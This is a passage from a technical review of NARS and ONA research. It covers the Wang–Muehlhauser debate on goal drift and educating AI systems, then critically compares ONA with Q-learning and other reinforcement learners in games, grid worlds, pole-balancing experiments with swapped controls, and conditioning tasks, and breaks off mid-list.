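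Wang accepts that a system with harmless original goals may end up doing harm. It might believe that *B* is a step towards *A* when achieving *B* makes *A* impossible. A system could avoid this problem by adopting only subgoals it can prove consistent with its original goals, but Wang thinks it would then be no more intelligent than a conventional computer. He argues that human culture depends on the same process, since people came to enjoy art and games for their own sake, whatever purposes these once served. The comparison explains why drift can be valuable, but people might still dislike a machine's new goals.

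In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that researched AI safety, challenged this view. He agreed that the means an agent adopts will change with experience, but argued that an advanced agent would protect its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Designers would therefore have to get the final goals right at the start. Wang had argued earlier in the exchange that an adaptive system's original goals will not always dominate its decisions, so making it behave well depends mainly on educating it, that is, on controlling its experience. He closed the discussion without answering Muehlhauser's point about final goals.

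The disagreement comes partly from a difference in architecture. Muehlhauser's argument applies to an agent that keeps judging its actions by a final goal. In NARS, an original goal is one item among many, and its priority can fade like that of any other item. The system can derive a subgoal of preserving the original goal, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue for educating adaptive systems. They argue that nobody can prove such a system safe in an unpredictable environment, even with its full source code, because its behaviour depends on experiences it has not yet had. A new system would start with little knowledge and few resources, like a baby. Its developers could choose what it learns, teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, watch for harmful skills or rapid self-improvement, and stop if they became uncomfortable. The paper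 does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

A commenter on the 2012 dialogue objected that people are not very good at bringing up children, and children at least have familiar drives and physical limits. Another answered that developers could control a machine's upbringing far more closely than parents control a child's. Such control is more plausible for a NARS program that starts empty than for a language model, which is trained on a vast amount of text before anyone talks to it. Wang also told Muehlhauser that even education cannot guarantee safety, since a well-meaning system can do damage out of ignorance. He saw this as a reason for more research on how such systems work, and he rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to slow work on capabilities while safety research catches up.

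### What is known about scale

Each ONA cycle takes a roughly constant amount of computation because every container has a fixed size and every cycle handles a limited number of events. This makes ONA's speed predictable, which is valuable in a robot. But as the environment becomes more complex, a larger share of what the system could learn or infer falls outside those limits, and the quality of its behaviour depends increasingly on whether it kept the right information.

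When the system learns from sequences, the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the event window. Doubling the window from 20 events to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780 and the number of groups of three from 1,140 to 9,880. Hammer found that a window longer than 20 did not raise ONA's scores in his games, but the games had only a few kinds of event, and he left longer sequences out of the comparison.

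The early tests of ONA were also small. In one, a neural network identified shapes in drawings and ONA answered questions about their positions, such as what lay to the left of an unfilled circle. ONA answered 80 per cent correctly within 50 inference steps. Each trial used 200 Narsese events and took nine seconds. ONA also played the video game Pong for 24 hours without failing or losing its skill, which is good evidence that it remains stable over time in an unchanging task.

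None of these tests varied the amount of knowledge in memory to see how the answers changed. Deep learning has a clear advantage here, because researchers have measured how a network's error falls as they add data, weights and computing power. NARS's concepts could in principle run in parallel on many processors, passing messages to one another, but Wang and colleagues recommended using a single thread at first. Parallel runs are hard to repeat exactly, which makes the control mechanism harder to debug and tune.

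## Experiments against Q-learning in games and grid worlds

ONA and Q-learning both start with no knowledge and update after every move, so incremental updating does not distinguish them in experiments comparing the two. These experiments mainly measure how quickly and reliably each program learns.

### Q-learning and the Markov property

Plain Q-learning corrects one table entry per move, by a fraction *α* of the error *δ* in its old estimate. If a reward comes after ten moves, only the entry for the tenth move rises at first. The ninth gains something the next time the agent passes that way, then the eighth, and so on. Hammer used a faster version with eligibility traces. Each pair of a situation *x* and an action *b* has a trace *e*(*x*, *b*), which grows by 1 whenever the agent takes that action there. After each move, the program applies the error to the whole table and then shrinks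 every trace:

*Q*(*x*, *b*) ← *Q*(*x*, *b*) + *α* *δ* *e*(*x*, *b*)

*e*(*x*, *b*) ← *γ* *λ* *e*(*x*, *b*)

Traces shrink by a factor of *γλ* with each move, where *γ* is the discount. Hammer chose *α* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.8, so each trace falls to 8 per cent of its previous size. Starting from an empty table, a first reward of 1 raises the entry for the last action by 0.1, the one before it by 0.008 and the one before that by 0.00064. With a more usual *γ* of 0.9, the increases would be 0.1, 0.072 and 0.052. Hammer's Q-learner therefore gave very little weight to later rewards.

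Q-learning's table also relies on the Markov property, which means that the current situation and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A photograph of a ball in the air lacks this property because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Adding an arrow for the ball's velocity brings it much closer. If the property fails, one table entry has to cover several situations that call for different actions, and its value becomes a blend of their values.

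### Three small games

Hammer gave both programs identical input. In Space Invaders, the program steers a ship and shoots at aliens. Its input is a single word that gives the enemy's position as left of, right of or in line with the ship. The program can move left, move right, shoot or do nothing, so the Q-learner's table has 12 entries. In Pong, the input gives the ball's position as left of, right of or level with the bat, and the actions are left, right, stop and nothing. In the third game, a robot in a grid looks for food among walls. It sees up to ten cells and receives one of six messages, such as food to the left or a wall straight ahead.

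On success, the Q-learner received a reward of 1 and ONA received its goal event. Each program played each game ten times, for 10,000 steps per run.

| Game | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without it | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

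Three of the four results are close to ties. In Space Invaders, ONA and the Q-learner learned at about the same speed on average, but the Q-learner's runs varied more, with some faster than most of ONA's and some slower. For the grid robot, Hammer's text gives Q-learning a slight lead at the end, but the table of final scores has ONA ahead, which also supports calling that game a draw.

The settings were not quite even. The Q-learner acted at random 30 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent in Pong, throughout each run. ONA started with the same rate of motor babbling but reduced it as its expectations rose, so it probably wasted fewer moves late in a run. On the other hand, Hammer switched off ONA's general reasoning to keep the comparison simple.

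The result is encouraging for a reasoning program, since Hammer's main aim was to show that one can learn this sort of behaviour at all. But the person who prepared the input had already solved much of the problem by deciding that the enemy's position relative to the ship mattered and reducing the screen to one of three words. Both programs then only had to find the right action for each word, and every word came up thousands of times, so neither had to generalise to a case it had not met.

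### What the stop action changed

Hammer attributes the gap in Pong to the Markov property. In this version of the game, the command "left" starts the bat moving, and it keeps moving until another command changes its course. Suppose the ball is level with the bat and the program does nothing. If its last command was "left", the bat slides past the ball, but if it was "stop", the bat stays where it is. The input and the action are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on an earlier command that the input does not show.

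The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", but ONA did in seven of ten runs. ONA found strong evidence that moving left when the ball is on the left leads to being level with the ball, and that stopping when level leads to a hit. Its evidence that moving left leads directly to a hit was mixed. Chaining the two well-supported beliefs gives a good way to play. Hammer credits ONA's window of recent events, which lets it learn that an action led to success several moves later.

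To test the explanation, Hammer removed the stop action and changed nothing else. Both programs then hit nearly every ball, and ONA learned faster on average. Hammer concludes that ONA matches Q-learning in ordinary tasks and beats it when the Markov property fails.

That second test supports a weaker conclusion than Hammer's. Without the stop action, the bat still kept moving after each command, so the input still hid the bat's direction, yet the Q-learner scored 0.97. Always steering towards the ball is evidently good enough. The same strategy was available in the first version, which offered the same actions plus one more. The Q-learner's table could therefore represent a near-perfect way to play, but the program failed to find it. ONA also did worse with the extra action. If its three failed runs scored about the same as the Q-learner, the other seven averaged about 0.88, compared with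 0.98 without the stop action.

The settings may also have contributed to the failure. This Q-learner uses traces to carry credit back over several moves, which a player needs when a command has a delayed effect. With *γ* at 0.1, the traces vanish almost at once. An action five moves before a hit gets about 1/24,000 of the credit of an action one move before it. In the earlier example with ONA's constant β at 0.8, the same ratio was about 40 per cent. A Q-learner with a higher *γ* might have learned more, and one whose input included the bat's direction would have needed a table of only 36 entries. Hammer tried neither, so the experiment shows that ONA copes better with a hidden variable than this particular Q-learner does, but leaves open how ONA compares with Q-learning in general.

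### Seven standard tasks

Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, moved to seven tasks that other people had designed, taken from OpenAI's Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. They ran each program ten times for 100,000 steps. Neither of them built ONA, but Hammer, who was also at Stockholm University when his own study appeared, advised them and proofread the paper. The study grew out of *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022), a course project that ran each task once and had the same winners.

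| Task | What the program has to do | Situations | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | Cross a 4 × 12 grid along the edge of a cliff | 37 | Q-learning |
| Taxi | Fetch a passenger and drop them at the right place | 404 reachable | Q-learning |
| FlappyBird | Flap through gaps between pipes | Two distances, rounded | Q-learning |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | Cross the ice without falling into a hole | 16 | ONA |
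| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | The same on a larger lake | 64 | ONA |
| Both lakes, slippery | The same, but the agent often slides sideways | 16 and 64 | ONA |

On slippery ice, the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other with equal probability. ONA learned to cross, but the Q-learner did not succeed reliably. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon conclude that the two methods are comparable on average and that NARS is especially promising where outcomes are uncertain.

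A simpler explanation could also account for the pattern of wins: the two programs received different feedback on most tasks. The Q-learner received the environment's own rewards. In CliffWalking it lost 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. In Taxi it lost 10 for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place and gained 20 for a delivery. In FlappyBird it was rewarded for every moment the bird stayed alive. ONA received only one signal, when it finished the task, so falling off the cliff returned it to the start without a penalty signal. On the frozen lake, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, including the holes. Those are the only tasks where the two programs had the same information, and ONA won all of them.

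This partly supports ONA, because learning from rare success is hard and useful. But ONA has no equivalent of a penalty, and Xu later found, in work on avoidance goals, that the usual way to write "avoid the cliff" in NARS can fail to work as intended. Penalties are a natural way to tell a machine what not to do, so a fairer test would have to give ONA that information some other way.

The FlappyBird setup put the Q-learner at a different disadvantage, but the Q-learner still won. The game reports the horizontal distance to the next pipe and the bird's height relative to the gap. For ONA, the experimenters rounded both numbers and joined them into one name, such as "138_-4". For the Q-learner, they added the absolute values of the two numbers, which gives 142. The Q-learner therefore could not distinguish a bird slightly above the gap from one equally far below it, though only the lower bird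 should flap. ONA's names preserved this difference, but ONA treated each name as unrelated to the others, so what it learned about "138_-4" did not help it with "138_-5". The authors acknowledge that a better mapping may exist.

Beikmohammadi and Magnússon thought that Hammer's extra "do nothing" action altered the tasks, so whenever ONA proposed no action, their program chose one at random. Some of the exploration in this study therefore came from their program rather than from ONA. This may have helped ONA in FrozenLake, where an agent that stops exploring too early never finds the goal.

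### Was Q-learning handicapped on the ice?

The Q-learner used the same settings for all seven tasks, including a learning rate of 0.7 and a discount of 0.618. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon picked the combination with the best average across the tasks, but these values look poor for slippery ice.

With a learning rate of 0.7, the Q-learner on slippery ice was mostly responding to its last one or two slides. If an action gives a reward of 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, its true value is 0.33. At that learning rate, one success raises the estimate to at least 0.7, and two failures in a row then cut it by 91 per cent. In the long run the estimate is typically off by about 0.35, which is more than the value itself. At a learning rate of 0.1, it is typically off by about 0.11.

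The low discount factor also harms Q-learning by favouring short, risky routes over longer, reliable ones. If one route reaches the goal in three moves but succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, and another takes ten moves and never fails, then with *γ* at 0.618 the short route is worth 0.15 and the safe one 0.013, so the agent should take the short route. With *γ* at 0.99, the values are 0.39 and 0.91, and the safe route is better. The experimenters counted successful crossings, which is not what Q-learning maximises with *γ* at 0.618. On the 8 × 8 lake, where the goal is at least 14 moves away, even a certain success is worth only 0.002 at the start.

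The schedule for random exploration may also have hurt the Q-learner. The share of random moves fell from 100 per cent to about 37 per cent after 100 attempts, 6 per cent after 300 and under 2 per cent after 500. Attempts can be short, because falling into a hole ends them. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every entry in its table is zero, so it has no reason to prefer any action. If it has not reached the goal before random moves become rare, it is unlikely to do so later.

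Noise cannot fully explain ONA's lead, because ONA was also ahead on the two lakes where the agent always moves as intended. A high learning rate does no harm there, since the same action always has the same result. Fading exploration is a better explanation for those two results. It is also a weakness of the usual practice, which Hammer had criticised for this reason, and ONA has the advantage that its default settings did not need such a schedule.

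The paper concedes that Q-learning might have solved the slippery lakes with other settings. It argues that settings which change over time have to suit a particular task, so they don't belong in a test of generality. This argument has some merit, and it matches Hammer and Lofthouse's rule that a general agent should keep the same settings everywhere. But the paper's own Q-learner had a schedule, and using one setting for seven tasks doesn't require a constant learning rate. The learning rate could be 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times the program has tried that action in that situation. This rule is the same in every environment, needs no tuning, and is nearly identical to the step size that revision gives ONA. After 100 tries, the estimate in the example would typically be off by less than 0.05.

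ONA's success on slippery ice is therefore good evidence that averaging over all past experience suits a world that is random but stable. It is weaker evidence for NARS as a whole, because a Q-learner can average in the same way. A method can also have the "best average" across tasks despite doing badly on the lakes, because a crossing earns only 1 point while a single fall in CliffWalking loses 100.

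### Rules that apply anywhere on the map

Another program from the same community tests generalisation more directly. Isaev's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Temple, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)*, combines a new version of NARS with a learner called the Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer (NACE). NACE works on grids of cells and has no words or high-level concepts. According to the project's description, *Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer*, it started from Berick Cook's AIRIS, a program that learns rules by watching what its actions change. NACE can also work with a partial view, and its developers want it to cope with random events and with worlds whose rules change. It borrows NARS's notions of frequency and confidence and its practice of counting evidence.

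PyPI's *NACE*, a re-implementation by another developer, shows what a rule looks like. Suppose the agent stands in a cell with food immediately to its right, moves right, and sees itself in the food's cell with its score up by one. The program stores this:

- *Action*: right.
- *Condition*: food in the target cell and the agent in the cell to its left.
- *Prediction*: the agent appears in the target cell, and the score rises by 1.

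The program also counts how often the prediction came true and failed. Because the rule describes positions relative to the target cell, that one observation applies to food anywhere on the map. A Q-learner whose table lists every combination of agent and food positions on a 10 × 10 grid would need 100 × 99 × 4 = 39,600 entries.

NACE uses its rules to plan several moves ahead, and its behaviour has three modes. At first it babbles, moving almost at random until it has worked out what its actions do. It then becomes curious, and heads for objects it is unsure about or has not seen for a while. Once it knows a way to raise its score, it follows that plan. The curious mode is the largest change from ONA, which explores by trying random actions. Seeking out the cell where its predictions are least certain should let an agent learn the rules of a small world in far fewer moves.

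Part of this efficiency comes from what the programmer supplies. The agent receives a grid in which every object has its own symbol. The re-implementation can also start with assumptions about space and the symmetry of the movement actions, so it has less to learn about each direction. These assumptions are sensible for a grid but would have to be replaced for other kinds of world. AXIOM, a game-learning system built by the company VERSES AI, similarly starts with the general idea that the world consists of objects and learns the particular objects itself.

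### The comparison with deep reinforcement learning

None of the Q-learning studies included a neural network in the comparison. An earlier cart-pole study did compare ONA with deep learners, but Hammer notes that the programs received different inputs, which weakens its results. The lack of a neural network matters little for the smallest tasks, because a table is enough when the input is one of three words. It matters more for FlappyBird, where a network could take the two distances as numbers and learn that 138 and 139 call for similar actions. It matters most for games on a screen, where a deep learner can start from the pixels, which ONA cannot read unless other software first turns them into statements.

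Of these experiments, the one with NACE comes closest to a test against strong reinforcement learners. Isaev ran NACE in MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, and reports that it learned from considerably less data than "most state-of-the-art" reinforcement learners while reaching a "respectably high" average reward. The abstract doesn't name the other learners or give figures, and "respectably high" suggests that some of them may have earned higher average rewards.

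The advantage in data is plausible, because MiniGrid is hard for methods that learn by trial and error. *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a typical task, in which an agent that sees only part of the world has to move an obstacle away from a door, find the key of the matching colour, open the door and pick up a blue box in the last room. It gets a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before that, so an agent that acts at random may go a very long time without feedback. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) tested several deep learners on eight MiniGrid tasks. On two complex tasks with rare rewards, a standard method called PPO improved little, even with a bonus for curiosity on at least one of them. The paper's own method, which narrows the set of actions by estimating which ones have an effect,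 began to improve markedly at around 300,000 steps, three times the length of a whole run in Beikmohammadi and Magnússon's study.

Rule learners unrelated to NARS show the same advantage. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) tested one in a 10 × 10 grid world where the agent must cross lava. The program failed once and reached the goal on its second attempt. PPO, which started with a network already trained to process images, first succeeded after about 129 attempts, and its performance began to stabilize only at around 300. The rules learned on the small grid also worked on a 100 × 100 grid without further learning. The paper acknowledges that a logic-based learner should be expected to win on grid worlds. Grids are already divided into discrete cells with clear relations, which suits explicit rules, so a win there is little evidence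 that the learner could handle images from a robot's camera.

So NACE's speed, if the dissertation's claim holds up, may come mostly from its relational rules. The non-axiomatic part, counting evidence for and against each rule, would help only when rules sometimes fail. *EvoBelief* (2026) offers a hint of this. It describes a language-model agent that learns explicit rules in MiniGrid and normally waits for independent confirmation before acting on one. Letting the agent act on a rule after a single supporting case barely changed its success rate, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result in that benchmark. NACE's demonstration with a moving cat is a better test of the benefits of confidence values.

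*EvoBelief* also shows that general knowledge can help or mislead an agent in these worlds. It tested agents in worlds with hidden rules that contradict what a language model would predict. In one episode, an agent without the rule-learning method picked up the red key to match a red door, tried it three times, and worked through the other keys until the blue one opened the door on its fourteenth step. It then failed three times to lift an object because the door was still open, and never closed it. Such agents were competent when the world matched their predictions and scored near zero when one hidden rule contradicted them. A program like NACE has no prior assumptions about keys and colours to mislead it, but it also has to learn by experiment that keys open doors. To address the problem, *EvoBelief* had the language model's agent learn and test its own explicit rules, which is close to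 what NACE does but uses no non-axiomatic logic.

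## Experiments in which the rules change

In the games and grid worlds, a strategy that worked at the start of a run still worked at the end. Wang's theory predicts that adaptive systems have an advantage where conditions change but keep some regularity, so testing this prediction requires changing the rules after the learner has mastered them.

### The ABA design

Psychologists have a standard design for experiments in which the rules change, called an ABA design. The experimenter records behaviour under one set of conditions (A1), changes them (B), and then restores the original ones (A2). A pigeon might get grain for pecking a red key, then only for pecking a green one, then for the red one again.

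Phase B measures how quickly the learner drops a habit that is no longer rewarded, and phase A2 measures how much of the first lesson it kept. If the pigeon returns to the red key within a few pecks, it has probably remembered the first lesson. If it takes as long as it did originally, the second lesson has replaced the first. A fast learner could also forget the first lesson and quickly relearn it, so the experimenter has to look at the learner's first few attempts in A2 as well as the time it takes to return to its earlier performance.

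### Balancing a pole with the controls swapped

*Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021) uses this design to compare ONA with four reinforcement learners. None of the researchers built ONA, although Thórisson, who designed AERA, shares much of Wang's outlook.

Their task was cart-pole, a common test in which a pole is hinged to the top of a sliding cart. Fifty times a second, the learner pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Success meant averaging 195 steps per attempt, or just under four seconds, over 100 attempts in a row.

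In phase B, the command "left" pushed the cart right and the command "right" pushed it left. Nothing else changed, so a learner that recognised the reversal could have swapped its commands and carried on. Phase A2 restored the original controls.

One of the reinforcement learners was a Q-learner that used a table. Another, a double deep Q-network (DDQN), replaces the table with a neural network and corrects for a tendency to overestimate rewards. The policy-gradient learner adjusts its choice of actions directly, without estimating the value of each. The actor-critic learner does the same but also learns to estimate the value of each situation. Eberding and colleagues ran most learners 30 times, the actor-critic 10 times in the plain condition, and ONA only 5 times.

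| Condition | When the controls changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | When the learner reached the success mark | All five learners got much worse at the first swap. The two Q-learners then reached the mark faster in each new phase. The policy-gradient and actor-critic learners took longer to retrain than to learn at first. ONA did about equally well in A1 and A2. |
| Signalled | The same, but an extra input showed which phase was on | The signal helped the DDQN, the actor-critic and ONA. The tabular Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner never reached the mark. |
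| Fixed length | After 250 attempts in A1 and after 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 in B | Only the actor-critic took part. The longer phase B lasted, the worse it did in A2. |

The fixed-length condition shows forgetting most clearly. The actor-critic had the same training in A1 every time, and the more it practiced with the swapped controls, the less it retained from A1. This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. The neural network used the same weights for both versions of the task, so learning one version made it unlearn the other.

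A signal lets the learner store a separate set of rules for each of the signal's values. A Q-learning table would then have separate entries for the two phases, and training in B could not damage what the Q-learner had learned in A1. The tabular Q-learner's failure is therefore surprising. Eberding and colleagues suspect that its settings, which they kept the same in every condition, were the cause. With the signal on, its entries for phase B would have been blank when that phase began, but by then it had already cut back its random exploration and slowed its learning.

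### Who recovered?

In their abstract, Eberding and colleagues write that only NARS reached comparable performance in A1 and A2, and that the other learners did not retain what they had learned. In their discussion, they write that after every swap the Q-learner and the DDQN reached the success mark sooner than in the previous phase. Someone who read only the abstract would think that ONA had done best, but might prefer a Q-learner after reading the discussion.

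Both statements could be true. A Q-learner's performance might collapse when the controls change, which counts against its memory, and still recover quickly. But according to the abstract, most learners also failed to regain their A1 performance in phase B. In the plain condition, a run moved on to A2 only after the learner had met the same success mark in B as in A1, so any shortfall must be in some other measure, such as the height of the curves. Eberding and colleagues plot the number of attempts that each run of the reinforcement learners needed to reach the mark, but for ONA they show only performance curves, so its recovery is hard to compare with that of the reinforcement learners. In the abstract, they also mention adding noise to phase B, but none of the three conditions includes it.

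The Q-learners probably improved partly because they made fewer random moves as time went on. Both began by choosing every move at random, and the share of random moves then fell gradually to a floor of 10 per cent for the tabular Q-learner and 1 per cent for the DDQN. No learner can balance a pole for long while it moves mostly at random, so neither could have reached the mark early in A1, however much it had learned. In B and A2 they no longer had this handicap. Eberding and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the Q-learners' continued exploration, which let them soon discover that the controls had changed, and this probably helped too.

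Eberding and colleagues also argue that a learner that can predict what its actions do, and notice when those predictions fail, should relearn the task in phase B at least as fast as it learned it in A1. At worst, it would start from scratch on an equally difficult task. This is a sensible minimum, but the two Q-learners also met it, although they predict only rewards. Relearning speed alone therefore cannot show whether a system understood the change.

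### Unequal conditions

Hammer remarked that unequal inputs weaken the cart-pole results, citing a 2020 paper by Eberding's group. The remark applies equally to the ABA study, because ONA cannot take in raw numbers. The policy-gradient, DDQN and actor-critic learners received exact values for the pole's angle and rate of turning and the cart's position and speed, while ONA and the tabular Q-learner received categories the experimenters chose by hand.

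ONA and the Q-learner also used different categories. ONA had four for each quantity, or 256 combinations, with boundaries close to the balance point. The Q-learner had twelve for the angle and six for each of the others, or 2,592 combinations, but many of these were useless. Its speed categories ran from −20 to 20 metres per second in steps of nearly seven. A cart pushed at full force from the centre leaves the track at about 6.6 metres per second, so in practice the Q-learner could tell only which way the cart was moving. ONA could also tell a slow drift from a fast one, because its boundaries lay at 0.3 metres per second. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that choosing categories for the Q-learner gave it some of the designers' knowledge, and the same is true of ONA.

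ONA also had a third action, which applied no force, while the reinforcement learners had to push one way or the other at every step. Applying no force had the same effect in every phase, so part of what ONA learned about it stayed valid when the controls were swapped.

Eberding and colleagues tuned each reinforcement learner only until it could do the task reliably, because they wanted to test how the learners coped with change rather than how well they could balance a pole. They list no settings for ONA, although it has some, such as the decision threshold, and choosing its categories amounts to tuning.

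They justify the five ONA runs by saying that its behaviour is deterministic. In the discussion, however, they describe it as starting with semi-random exploration and later settling on a fixed solution. Because ONA finds its solution partly by chance, five runs give little idea of how often it would find a poor one.

The study is good evidence that the change badly disrupted all five learners, although a person would probably work it out within a few attempts. Its evidence that ONA retains more than the others is promising but weak. The experiment that would test this best, which made phase B progressively longer, included only the actor-critic.

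### Conditioning ONA like an animal

Besides using the ABA design from psychology, *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) treats ONA like an animal in an operant conditioning experiment. In *operant conditioning*, the consequences of an action change how often the animal repeats it. For example, a thirsty rat can learn to turn around when it hears techno and to press a lever when it hears classical music, if water follows each correct response. Because ONA is a program, the experimenter can also switch off parts of it and see which tasks it can still learn. Johansson switched off everything except its reasoning about time and action.

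On each trial, ONA received statements such as "A1 is on the left" and "A2 is on the right", followed by a goal, G. It then chose left or right. In training, the experimenter supplied G after a correct choice and negative evidence for G after a wrong one. Trials came in blocks of 12. ONA got no feedback before training or in the tests.

| Task | Correct choice | Training trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
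| Simple discrimination | A1, on whichever side it appears | 36 | 100% from the second training block, and 100% in a 36-trial test |
| Changing contingencies, before the reversal | A1 | 48 | 100% after two training blocks, and 100% in a 24-trial test |
| Changing contingencies, after the reversal | A2 | 48 | 75% in the last training block, then 91.7% in a 24-trial test |
| Conditional discrimination | B1 if the sample is A1, B2 if the sample is A2 | 72 | Over 75% after two training blocks, and 100% in a 36-trial test |

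The conditional task is harder because the correct side depends on both the sample and the position of the options. Suppose the sample is A1, B1 is on the right, and ONA happens to choose right. That success supports the full rule, "A1 is the sample and B1 is on the right, so go right", but also two simpler ones, "B1 on the right, so go right" and "A1 is the sample, so go right". The simpler rules start with slightly higher confidence (0.21 and 0.16, against 0.15) because they combine fewer events, so ONA acts on them first and makes mistakes. Each mistake adds negative evidence to the simpler rules but not to the full one, until ONA acts on the full rule instead. During training, the average confidence of the four full rules rose from 0.13 to 0.70.

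These experiments did not compare ONA with another learner. A Q-learning table would need only four entries for the first two tasks and eight for the third, so a reinforcement learner could probably manage them too. Johansson gives one accuracy figure per block and does not report how results varied between runs. Accuracy before training on the reversal task was below 25 per cent, well under the 50 per cent expected from guessing, possibly because ONA sometimes made no choice.

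The most informative result of the reversal task is that ONA took longer to unlearn a rule than to learn it. Starting with no knowledge, it reached 100 per cent correct within 24 trials, but after the reversal and 36 trials of retraining it still chose wrongly a quarter of the time. It did adapt, with no new settings and no signal that the rules had changed. Johansson did not go on to restore the original rule, so this AB experiment offers no evidence about retention.

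### Does accumulated evidence slow unlearning?

The logic of NARS predicts this result. A new observation moves a belief's frequency by a fraction of 1/(*w* + 1), so a belief based on many observations changes slowly.

Johansson works through one failure after the reversal. Before the failure, ONA believed that choosing left when A1 was on the left led to G, with a frequency of 0.98 and a confidence of 0.41, which corresponds to about 0.7 units of evidence. The failure contributed evidence with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.19, or about 0.23 units. Revision combined them into a frequency of 0.74 and a confidence of 0.48. The earlier evidence weighed about three times as much as the failure, so the frequency fell by about a quarter.

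By the end of the simple discrimination task, the average confidence of such beliefs was 0.82, which corresponds to about 4.6 units of evidence. The same failure would then lower the frequency by only about 5 per cent.

A designer could counter this in two obvious ways, and ONA as Hammer describes it does neither. One is to cap confidence. Under a cap of 0.9, no belief could hold more than nine units of evidence, so each full new observation would move the frequency at least a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Once a belief reached the cap, revision would become learning at a fixed rate. Hammer's definitions set no cap, so evidence can build up indefinitely.

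The other way is to let old evidence fade. ONA has a time discount, the constant β, but it applies to the gap between an action and its result. Once recorded, a success keeps the same weight for as long as the belief remains in memory, so one from the first day counts as much as one from a minute ago. The OpenNARS term for these stored implications is "eternal beliefs".

Assuming failure in advance also does less than it might to help ONA adapt. In the earlier example, each prediction adds 0.1 units of negative evidence and each success adds 0.65 units of positive evidence, so after 20 successes a belief has 13 positive units and 2 negative. If the action then stops working and ONA gets no direct report of this, each failure adds only 0.1 negative units, and it takes 110 failures to bring the frequency down to one half. If the environment reports every failure, and a report weighs as much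 as a success, it takes 15. Johansson's experiment did report failures, but a robot whose gripper stops working may get no such report.

### How ONA changes its behaviour anyway

ONA can act differently once a rival belief has a higher expectation than the old one, even if it has not disproved the old belief. Suppose that each trial counts as one unit of evidence and that an action has worked 20 times out of 20. If another action has worked three times out of three, its expectation is 0.875. The old action's expectation falls below that after three failures, when its frequency is still 0.87. If the other action has been tried only once, successfully, the switch takes seven failures.

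The rival is unlikely to get its first few successes unless ONA resumes motor babbling, its random exploration, because ONA rarely tries anything else while it has a belief it relies on. According to the 2020 design paper from OpenNARS, ONA stops babbling with an action once the relevant implication has "sufficient confidence". In the version that Hammer described two years later, babbling depends on expectation. Failures count as evidence, so they raise confidence, but they lower expectation. Only a rule based on expectation therefore makes ONA explore again when a belief it relies on begins to fail, as Johansson describes it doing after the reversal.

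Once the newer action has taken over, ONA has little reason to try the old one, so the old action's record hardly changes. Suppose that record is 100 successes and 10 failures, which gives an expectation of 0.91. When the experimenter restores the original rules, the newer action starts to fail. If it has 100 successes behind it, about ten failures lower its expectation to that of the old action, and ONA switches back without having to relearn the old action. This may be why ONA performed similarly in A2 and A1 on the cart-pole task.

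The same arithmetic suggests that ONA would do worse after a long phase B. If the newer action had succeeded 1,000 times, it would have to fail about 100 times before ONA switched back. The actor-critic also did worse after a long phase B, but that was because training had overwritten its old knowledge, whereas ONA would still have the knowledge and be slow to use it. Fixed-length runs with ONA could test this and also show whether ONA had dropped the old implication to make room for others.

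The averaging over all its experience that makes ONA slow to unlearn also keeps it stable, which helped it on Beikmohammadi and Magnússon's slippery ice. An average cannot distinguish bad luck in a stable world from a change in the world, but the order of events often can. If an action has worked 99 times out of 100, three failures in a row would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Revision gives those failures the same weight as if they had occurred months apart.

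According to Eberding and colleagues, AERA marks a model as "strong" once enough evidence supports it. If a strong model suddenly fails, AERA assumes that the context has changed, not that the model was wrong. It sets the model aside and reloads it when the old context returns. This behaviour helps in an ABA experiment, and the logic of NARS seems to allow it too. AERA was not included in the 2021 comparison, but Eberding and colleagues planned to run it next on a dynamic task, with their ABA design in mind.

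### Learning rules that a cue can switch

A learner can avoid unlearning if the situation contains a cue to which rules apply. The cue was the phase signal in the cart-pole study and the sample in Johansson's conditional task. Words such as "same" and "opposite" are cues of this kind in ordinary life, since the right answer to a question depends on which of them it contains.

Relational Frame Theory, a behavioural account of language, holds that people learn to relate things by contextual cues, whatever the things look like, and can then infer relations they weren't taught. Someone who learns that A is the opposite of B can infer that B is the opposite of A. If they also learn that A is the opposite of C, they can infer that B and C are the same. Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse (2025), in *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS*, tested whether NARS could make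 such inferences.

On each trial, NARS saw a cue (SAME or OPPOSITE), a sample symbol and two options, and had to match the sample to one of them. The experiment had three phases, each with four blocks of 16 trials:

1. *Training the general rules.* With symbols called X, Y and Z, NARS learned pairs in one direction, the same pairs in reverse, and the combinations that follow from them.
2. *Teaching new pairs.* With new symbols, it learned how the A symbols related to the B symbols and to the C symbols.
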